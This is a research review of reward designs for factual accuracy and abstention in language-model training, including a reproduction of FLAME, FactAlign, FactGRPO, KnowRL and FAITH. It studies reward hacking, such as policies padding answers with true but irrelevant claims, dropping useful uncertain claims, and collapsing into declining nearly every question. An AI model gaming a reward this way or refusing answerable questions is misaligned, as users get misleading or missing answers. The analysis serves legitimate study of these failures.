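The grouping changes how much the expected reward rises when the policy improves on one criterion. Suppose there are six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three. In a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting one criterion by 0.1 always adds 0.017 to the expected reward. With grouping, if the criteria are independent, it adds 0.5 × 0.1 × the probability of meeting the other two in the group. That is 0.041 if the policy meets each of those two 90% of the time, but only 0.0045 if one of them is a difficult decision that it gets right 10% of the time. Improving on the easy criteria therefore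 adds little reward until the policy also gets the difficult decision right.

Before training, the researchers also measured these incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how many points the reward changed. Their method, ProRubric, groups the criteria, rewrites each group as one description, and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which an answer gets no reward for that group.

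| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing alone changed each reward by about one point, so removing the key advice barely lowered the first two rewards. Developers could run the same check on ordinary attributes, for example by inserting a false claim into good answers and seeing whether the total reward falls.

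Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge with graded scores can separate good from bad answers more widely on one criterion than on another. If good and bad answers score 0.9 and 0.1 on the first criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on the second, the first has four times the effect. The same problem arises with attributes whose scores have unequal spread.

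ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones, beating the weighted sum on both. The untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, partly because it gave conservative answers that got the main decision right but met few of the detailed criteria. The damage from the weighted sum also depended on the field. Two judges that were not given the criteria preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but both preferred the model trained with the weighted sum for writing and dialogue. In science the judges disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

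## Experiments that add a reward for factual accuracy in long answers

The scores compared so far come from a judge who reads the whole answer. Several teams have instead added a reward based on claim-by-claim checks by tools such as VeriScore. The simplest such reward is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. A policy can raise its precision by writing less or by changing the subject, so most teams combine it with something else.

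### How a policy can exploit factual precision

Suppose that evidence supports F of an answer's T claims, so its precision is F/T. Adding a claim with probability p of being right raises the expected precision only if p is greater than F/T. For an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30, the threshold is 80%, so a policy rewarded for precision gains by leaving out any claim it is less than 80% sure of, however useful to the reader. Each omission raises the precision and therefore the threshold. If this continues, only the claim the model is surest of remains. Huang and Chen (2024) likewise point out in *FactAlign* that a model can get a very high score by stating one fact.

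Precision also doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from researchers at Meta, gives the extreme case of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the user asks. Something similar happened in the researchers' early experiments when the policy was asked who Leon Wildes is. It wrote that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

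To discourage short answers, Huang and Chen use F1@K, which combines precision with detail, and set K to 100. They train the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which is related to DPO but needs a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, so even an answer with no false claims needs more than 60 claims to pass. Because KTO doesn't need pairs, they could also label single sentences, which count as good only if evidence supports every claim in them. These sentence labels reward only precision, so only the answer labels discourage short answers. Neither label depends on relevance, but Huang and Chen also mixed in general preferences from UltraFeedback to keep the model helpful.

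### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The Meta researchers put all three qualities into one reward:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

The first term is nearly the same as precision, and the added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. For the third term, the untrained model writes its own answer and then judges whether the policy's answer is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

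Consider three invented answers to one question. A is short and entirely correct. B is detailed and on topic, with some mistakes. C is mostly about something else but almost free of errors. If the judge prefers only B to the reference answer, the rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | λ = 0, μ = 0 | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
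| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| B | 24 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| C | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

The relevance term raises B's reward above A's but not above C's. With λ at 0, B would get the highest reward only if μ were greater than 0.16.

The added 1 has the useful side effect of making the first term reward detail even when λ is 0, as Amatya and colleagues point out. If every claim is correct, that term is only 0.50 for an answer with one claim, but 0.80 with four and 0.98 with fifty. A positive λ lowers how confident the policy must be in an extra claim for adding it to raise the expected reward. For answer B, that threshold is 77% when λ is 0 and 69% when λ is 0.1, so a policy trained with the larger λ should write more and make more mistakes.

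"I don't know" contains no claims, so it gets 0 from the first two terms, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. A policy that cannot answer a question gets a higher reward by saying so and then adding true statements about something related, as in the Leon Wildes example.

### What each term did in training

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 questions, using the most precise of ten answers to each, so that it learned to reason before answering. They then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers per question. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

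| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
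| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The policy trained on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%. It gave more supported claims than the untrained model, so a lack of detail can't explain why the judge liked its answers less. The researchers suspect that some of its facts were barely relevant to the question.

The first four trained policies form a 2×2 factorial design, with and without the relevance and detail terms. Without the relevance term, adding the detail term raised precision by 4.8 points and lowered the win rate by 6.6. With the relevance term, it lowered precision by 1.0 point and the win rate by 2.6. The gain in precision is surprising, since longer answers have more room for error. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy had added general statements that were true but irrelevant. These are easy to get right,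 so they raise both precision and detail. The highest precision in the table, 74.5, is therefore probably due mostly to such statements rather than to better answers to the questions.

The relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points without the detail term and by 14.9 points with it. The researchers chose precision and relevance for their main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. With λ at 0.1, the policy made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but its win rate was only 45.7%. It also made more unsupported claims than the main model (17.0 against 10.8), as expected from the lower threshold.

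If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of these win rates is about 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. The main model's 54.4% is clearly above 50%, but 51.8% may not be. The average also combines test sets with different win rates, from 65.2% on LongFact, a set of questions written by GPT-4, to 47.1% on Factory, a set of difficult questions that people have checked.

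In the supervised stage, fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers raised average precision from 45.0 to 55.9, but it also shortened answers and reduced the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. The judge still preferred these shorter answers in 51.0% of comparisons. Answers that drifted off topic, however, lost to the untrained model's in this study.

The researchers also trained a policy with DPO, which reached a precision of 67.8 but a win rate of only 37.8%. They credit GRPO's better result to both the reward and the training on fresh answers. The ablation can separate these two effects. The DPO pairs reflected precision alone (with the lengths of the two answers kept within about 10% of each other), so the fair comparison is with the GRPO policy trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Of the 16.6-point difference in win rate between DPO and the main model,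 5.7 points can therefore be attributed to the training method and 10.9 to the relevance term.

The test is fairly independent of the reward. In training, the researchers used a faster version of VeriScore with a different language model, and they judged relevance with an 8-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore credit claims in the same way, and no person checked the answers.

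### A second team's weights

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar conflict with a different reward. Before training, the team at Baidu sampled eight answers per question from the untrained model and kept the claims that Wikipedia supports as a checklist. The reward has three factual parts: how many checklist items the answer covers, how often it is right about the items it mentions, and the average score that a truthfulness model gives to its claims. This last part has no added 1, so a single safe claim can earn full marks. These are results for Qwen2.5-14B, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32 or 64, up to a maximum of 100%:

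| Weight on coverage, checklist accuracy, truthfulness | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone cut recall almost in half on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues conclude that this reward makes the model too cautious. On LongFact, however, the same trained model had slightly higher recall than the untrained model and 11 points more precision, yet the judge preferred the untrained model's answers. Either the trained model's facts were less relevant, or the judge counted the untrained model's false claims as extra detail.

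In Li and colleagues' runs that started from a fine-tuned model, adding a reward for the number of claims to a reward for precision raised the win rate on LongFact from 29.6% to 70.3%. This contradicts Meta's experiment, where adding the detail term to precision lowered the win rate. The difference may arise because the two judges were given different definitions of a helpful answer. Li and colleagues told their judge to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors long lists of facts, while the Meta researchers used AlpacaEval's instructions, under which answers are judged by how well they follow the request.

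### FLAME

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept factual accuracy and instruction following separate instead of adding them into a single reward. For their standard training, they first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers. They then had the model rate its own answers for how well they followed instructions, and trained it with DPO on the resulting preference pairs.

FLAME changes both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but only for instructions that the model itself classifies as calling for facts. For these instructions, supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. This choice was based on a pilot study of biographies with Llama 2 7B. Letting the model look up evidence raised its factual precision from 39.1 to 55.4, but fine-tuning it to write these better biographies without the evidence lowered its precision to 35.7, compared with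 37.9 after fine-tuning on biographies it had written unaided. DPO that preferred the evidence-based biographies to the unaided ones lowered precision to 23.5, whereas DPO on pairs of unaided biographies ranked by precision raised it to 41.6. Lin and colleagues argue that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to assert things it does not know. Preferring the more accurate answer can therefore make a model less truthful if that answer contains facts the model lacks.

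In the DPO stage, FLAME adds a second set of preference pairs. For each factual instruction, a separate reward model computes the precision of four answers, and the most and least precise ones form a pair. FLAME drops the pair if the two answers' instruction-following scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, differ by more than 0.5. For example, if one answer had a precision of 0.9 and an instruction-following score of 2, and the other had 0.4 and 4, training on the pair would make the model more precise but less helpful. Dropping such pairs makes precision and helpfulness less correlated in the factuality data, so training on it should reduce helpfulness less.

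Readers can separate the two changes using the published results. Precision is measured on biographies, and the win rate is measured on AlpacaEval against the model with standard training.

| Supervised answers | DPO pairs | Win rate | Precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Human | Instruction following | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
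| Human | Factuality | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Human and own | None | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human and own | Instruction following | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Human and own (FLAME) | Both | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training for instruction following alone added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones per biography, so the model became more helpful by this measure but less accurate. On factual AlpacaEval instructions, however, its precision rose from 38.6 to 41.6. Training on factuality alone made biographies more accurate but less helpful by the same measure, and the win rate was about nine points lower than with standard training.

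FLAME's precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher than with standard training. Most of this gain came from FLAME's supervised stage, which added 4.0 points when the DPO pairs covered only instruction following and 3.0 when they also covered factuality. The factuality pairs added 2.6 points after standard supervised training and 1.6 after FLAME's. FLAME is therefore weaker evidence for a factuality reward than the 5.6-point gain suggests.

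The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness is based on its win rate of 51.2%. With 805 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 55%, which rules out a large loss if the judge is reliable. However, the judge compared answers to general AlpacaEval instructions, only about 30% of which call for facts.

Lin and colleagues also tried choosing the extra pairs by a weighted sum of the instruction-following score (weight 1) and precision (weight 5). This gave a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1, compared with 51.7% and 44.9 when they chose pairs by precision with the filter. Both differences are within the noise, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer separate rewards to a sum.

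### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, Meta's method (which they call FactGRPO), KnowRL and FAITH. The last two also reward a model for declining questions. The researchers first repeated each method as closely as they could in its original setting, then applied all five to the same model.

For FLAME, they retrained the 70-billion-parameter model in four versions:

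| Training | Precision, published | Precision, reproduced | Win rate, published | Win rate, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Supervised and DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FLAME, supervised stage only | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 37.7 |

In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, FLAME again beat standard training on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. The reproduction did not confirm the claim about helpfulness, as the win rate fell to 37.7%. The new judge and the substitute reward models may explain the drop, but so may the training data. Half of the shortfall was already there after the supervised stage, when FLAME's win rate was 19.3%, against 26.1% for ordinary supervised training. In that stage, Lin and colleagues had included examples of how to evaluate answers, which Amatya and colleagues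 left out of the FLAME version. The reproduction shows that FLAME's recipe can reduce helpfulness, but not that it did so in the original experiment.

The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the Llama 3 8B model it came from, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When Amatya and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2B themselves without the general preferences from UltraFeedback, the score fell by 2.6 points. In the published results, the score rose by 24.8 points with the general preferences and fell by 0.4 without them. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on combining the general preferences with the factuality labels. General preferences tend to favor longer answers, and F1@100 depends heavily on length, so they may have raised the score more by adding detail than by improving accuracy. The reproduction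 did not include a run on the general preferences alone, which would show how much the factuality labels add.

FactGRPO barely improved precision in Amatya and colleagues' run. Precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 on biographies, where Meta had reported a rise from 25.9 to 47.1, and from 61.9 to 64.7 on factual AlpacaEval instructions, where Meta had reported 60.2 to 79.7. The number of supported claims fell on both. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain than Meta's because they ran 400 training steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's parameters. The average reward hardly rose during the run, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The result is weak evidence of what the full method can do.

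### Five methods on one model

For the common tests, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and scored every model's long answers with VeriScore. They then scored the answers again after a language model removed claims that did not help answer the question.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter | Precision, general instructions | Precision after filter, general instructions |
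|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 0.325 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 0.324 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 0.326 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 0.342 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 0.291 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.036 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

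No method was significantly better than the untrained model on these tests or on short questions, with two exceptions, both for biographies after filtering. FAITH had higher precision (37.2) because its answers were very short, at about three words and 0.4 supported claims on average, and its F1@20 was close to zero. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's. The cutoff of 20 claims (K) was the median number in answers from an earlier group of models. Adding the final FactGRPO model to that group would raise K to 23, and the gain would no longer be significant.

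When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO's precision was also significantly higher than the untrained model's. Overall, the tests rule out gains as large as those published in the models they trained, but not gains of a point or two.

FactGRPO also changed the model's short answers, and accuracy alone is a misleading measure of the change. On TruthfulQA, the share of correct answers fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but the share of false answers also fell, from 47.6% to 40.1%, because the model declined to answer 36.8% of questions instead of 10.8%. On SimpleQA, it declined far fewer questions than before, and false answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4%. The model gave nearly the same results after the supervised stage alone, so the factuality reward did not cause either change.

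Results from the supervised stage also raise doubt about the published gain. Meta reported that this stage alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9 to 36.5. Amatya and colleagues used the 3,000 training examples that Meta released, but precision rose only from 35.1 to 35.3. The short reinforcement learning run cannot explain this difference. The two teams' figures for the same model before training also differ by about nine points, which could be because they used different sets of biographies and may have run VeriScore differently.

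### Irrelevant claims

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of every model that gave long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. Amatya and colleagues take this as evidence of reward hacking by FactGRPO, and they show that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. In one of their examples, from a first training run, the policy was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term.

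But the same filter also lowered the untrained model's score, by 6.8 points on biographies and 12.7 on general instructions. FactGRPO lost less on biographies (4.1 points) and slightly more on general instructions (15.3). Most of the irrelevant claims therefore reflect how the model already wrote before training. The reproduction shows that such claims raise the reward, but the evidence that training on the reward produces more of them comes from Meta's own ablation.

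The filter also removes too many claims. In the hand check of 300 claims, among those on which the two researchers agreed, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The true drops in precision may be only about half as large as the measured ones.

The first FactGRPO run had left out the relevance term, and Amatya and colleagues repeated it with the term included. The change made little difference to accuracy on short questions or to the share of irrelevant claims. The scores for long answers were also similar:

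| Reward | Biographies: precision | F1@20 after filter | General instructions: precision | F1@19 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without relevance | 36.0 | 0.357 | 63.1 | 0.491 |
| With relevance | 34.2 | 0.343 | 62.5 | 0.492 |

In Meta's experiment, the relevance term also hardly changed precision, but it raised the win rate by 10.9 points. Amatya and colleagues report a win rate only for the run with the term, where a judge preferred the policy's answers to the untrained model's about a third of the time. They did not test whether the term changed the win rate.

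### What the reproduction leaves open

Besides keeping the FactGRPO run short, Amatya and colleagues departed from FLAME's method in an important way when they tested it on the common model. They reused the supervised data from their 70-billion-parameter reproduction, so the 8-billion-parameter model learned from the answers of a different, larger model. Lin and colleagues' main finding was that a model should learn facts from its own answers, so a failure under these conditions is roughly what one would expect from their pilot study.

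Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's answers scored lower on FLAME's factuality reward, per thousand words, than the untrained model's did. FactAlign's answers scored only slightly higher on FactAlign's reward, and FactGRPO's scored higher on its own mainly because no other model used the required format. If training did not raise its own reward, the benchmark results cannot show how raising that reward would affect truthfulness or helpfulness.

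The researchers wrote to all five original teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time the researchers finished their own paper. The current version of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* dates from July 2026, three months before the reproduction. Meta has released its training code and data, so another team could run FactGRPO at full length, with and without the relevance term. However, the original run used 40 high-end processors for training alone.

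## Experiments that reward admitting ignorance or error

Meta's factuality reward does little to encourage a policy to admit ignorance. Other teams have given abstention its own score, mostly on short factual questions, where a judge can mark each answer as correct, false or declined.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose that a policy would answer a question correctly with probability p. If a correct answer earns c, a false one w and an abstention a, answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. This is more than a if

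p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The three scores therefore set the confidence above which a policy should answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried four sets of scores, and Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, used a fifth:

| Reward | Correct | False | Abstention | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL, binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
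| TruthRL, abstention penalised | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| TruthRL, default | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| TruthRL, abstention rewarded | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 |

With either of the first two rewards, a guess never earns less than an abstention, however unlikely it is to be right. Penalising false answers doesn't change this if abstentions get the same penalty.

Developers often train reasoning models on accuracy alone. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) used TruthfulQA and two similar benchmarks to compare six pairs of models, in which only one model of each pair was trained for long reasoning. They report much higher error rates for the reasoning models on all three benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence that the reward encourages guessing. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating the written reasoning of another model,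 DeepSeek-R1. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and its counterpart got right, and traced most of the errors to mistaken reasoning steps.

GRPO applies the threshold to each question separately. If a group of eight answers contains two correct ones, five false ones and one abstention, the default TruthRL scores give a mean reward of −0.375. The abstention is above average, so training makes it more likely. With five correct answers and two false ones, the mean is +0.375, and training makes the abstention less likely. In general, an abstention scores above the group's mean if the share of correct answers among those attempted is below the threshold. The policy directly learns when to abstain on the training questions, but to abstain sensibly on new ones, it also needs some internal sign of whether it can answer correctly.

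### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without documents in the prompt, and had a larger model judge the answers. On CRAG with documents, Llama's false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The share of questions Llama answered fell from 92.3% to 76.0%, so about two thirds of the drop in false answers came from more abstentions and one third from more correct answers.

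Over all four question sets, the models gave up many more answers:

| Model | Documents | Answered, before | Answered, after | Correct, before | Correct, after | False, before | False, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | 91.8 | 63.2 | 37.7 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama | No | 85.2 | 51.5 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 53.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen | Yes | 85.1 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen | No | 84.1 | 31.5 | 22.7 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 12.9 |

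Without documents, Qwen answered fewer than a third of the questions after training. Its share of correct answers fell by only 4.1 points, while its share of false answers fell by 48.5 points. Whether this makes it less helpful depends on the user, since someone who checks every answer may prefer a guess to no answer, but someone who relies on the answers without checking them will not.

The untrained model is also an easy baseline to beat, because training on the same questions with the binary reward raises accuracy too. When given documents, Llama trained with the binary reward answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% falsely, and almost never abstained. Compared with that model, TruthRL gave 7.8 percentage points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer false ones.

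Wei and colleagues' main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. On MuSiQue, the set with the hardest multi-step questions, both trained models scored below 0 with and without documents, from −0.6 to −7.7. They abstained much more than before training, but still answered too many questions they were more likely to get wrong than right.

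Teaching abstention by imitation transferred worse than TruthRL. R-Tuning, one of the baselines, changes the label to "I don't know" for every training question that the model never answers correctly in 256 attempts, then fine-tunes the model on the new labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the untrained model's 83.0%.

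Training on the model's newly generated answers also seems to reduce false answers. After DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, 43.7% of the model's answers on CRAG were false. Repeating DPO with new pairs lowered this to 29.5% after three rounds, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

### Three scores for abstaining

To test the score for abstention itself, Wei and colleagues trained Llama with each of the three values and tested it on CRAG with documents. The last three columns weigh the same results in different ways, giving each abstention −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points in the evaluation:

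| Abstention score in training | Correct | False | Abstained | Evaluated at −0.5 | Evaluated at 0 | Evaluated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The changes roughly follow the thresholds. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of false answers and 1.1 points of correct ones, so about 13% of the answers given up were correct, compared with a predicted range of 25% to 50%. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of false answers and 6.1 points of correct ones, so about 63% were correct, within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. These are net changes between separate training runs, so an exact match would be surprising.

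Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstentions is best, but this conclusion depends on their evaluation also scoring abstentions as neutral. If an abstention is instead worth half as much as a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstentions scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Developers first have to decide how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. The experiment shows that the reward can move the policy in the direction they choose.

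The neutral score also depends on an accurate judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model judging the training answers with a simple rule-based check, the policy abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. Such a checker tends to reject correct answers worded differently from the reference, which acts like a large reward for abstaining. If it accepts only a share s of correct answers, the policy should answer only if its probability p of being correct is above 0.5/s. With s at 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and with s below 0.5, the policy should abstain even when certain.

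### KnowRL

KnowRL adds two terms to its scores for correct, false and declined answers. One is +1 or −1 for the output format. The other is the share of facts in the model's written reasoning that an external knowledge base supports. In Ren and colleagues' formula, every output gets this factual term, so it changes the threshold for answering only if the reasoning before answers is more or less factual than the reasoning before refusals. Amatya and colleagues, who reproduced the method, say the term applies only to false answers, which would reduce the penalty for being wrong. If half the facts behind a false answer are supported, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.60, and if all of them are, it falls to 0.50.

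Ren and colleagues trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 300 questions each from SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Questions | Correct, before | Correct, after | False, before | False, after | Declined, before | Declined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | SimpleQA | 5 | 5 | 234 | 173 | 61 | 122 |
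| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Chinese SimpleQA | 18 | 20 | 205 | 175 | 77 | 105 |
| Skywork-OR1 | SimpleQA | 7 | 6 | 229 | 181 | 64 | 113 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Chinese SimpleQA | 27 | 22 | 201 | 157 | 72 | 121 |

Nearly all of the drop in false answers came from refusals. These tests provide little evidence for Ren and colleagues' claim that the training teaches a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, because almost every answer was wrong to begin with. If the models had chosen at random which additional questions to decline, about 46 of their 57 correct answers would have remained. The trained models gave 53 correct answers, and the difference could be due to chance.

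KnowRL's check on the reasoning may also add little. When Ren and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with TruthRL's simpler reward, it answered 61.0% of SimpleQA questions falsely and declined 37.7%. With KnowRL, it answered 57.7% falsely and declined 40.7%. With Skywork, TruthRL led to fewer false answers than KnowRL on SimpleQA but more on the Chinese questions.

In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, whether the policy collapsed into refusing nearly everything depended on the training settings and on the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of training questions that the policy declined in each fifth of the run, with the paper's settings and with those in the released code, which has a higher learning rate:

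| Settings | Supervised stage | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Paper | No | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| Released code | Yes | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Released code | No | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

They also found a formatting error in the released code that cut off part of the reasoning before the fact check, which left two fifths of the responses without any facts to score. Fixing it did not prevent the collapse, which they attribute to the learning rate and the missing supervised stage.

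These settings determine how quickly a policy comes to refuse every question, but the scores give it the incentive to do so. A model that gets most training questions wrong is far below the threshold of two thirds and earns more by declining nearly all of them. The average reward in the one stable run was −0.64. If that figure is the plain sum of the three terms, a policy that always declined would have earned at least 0, even with the format wrong every time. So the stable run, unlike the collapsed ones, probably failed to maximise its reward. Its supervised stage had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a sample of 300 questions, which left few refusals for training to reinforce. Once a policy has collapsed, GRPO cannot reverse it, because a group made up only of refusals gives no training signal in favour of answering.

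The KnowRL model that Ren and colleagues released is close to this state. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues measured a rise in accuracy from 2.00% to 5.71%, similar to the published rise they quote, from 1.92% to 4.56%. But this measure leaves out refusals:

| Model | Correct | False | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 440 | 51 | 2.00% |
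| Released KnowRL model | 2 | 33 | 465 | 5.71% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Two correct answers out of 35 is also weak evidence of any improvement, since a model with the original accuracy would do at least that well about one time in six. The released model declines 93% of questions, more than twice the rate in Ren and colleagues' table. It is more truthful than before, but nearly useless for answering this kind of question.

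### FAITH

FAITH, a method described by Amatya and colleagues, gives the policy an estimate of what it knows before it answers. The method samples several answers to each training question and measures their consistency. It uses this to assign the question one of four states, based on whether the model has the knowledge and whether its answers reflect it. A second model learns to predict the state, which then goes into the prompt. PPO trains the policy with a reward of +2, +1, −1 or −2 that depends on the state and is meant to favour appropriate refusals. A final stage corrects answers with retrieved text.

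In the reproduction, which used Llama 3 8B and omitted the retrieval stage, the policy almost never declined a question, although the predicted state marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in the four test sets as unknown. The policy answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones, so the prediction was informative, but the policy did not use it to abstain. This is probably because the supervised stage trains on short reference answers, so the policy rarely or never wrote a refusal that the reward could reinforce.

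The same supervised stage explains FAITH's failure on long prompts. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after supervised training and stayed at 3 after PPO. The reward neither caused nor reversed this. The reward model learned from labels that count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or is part of it, so a fragment can count as correct.

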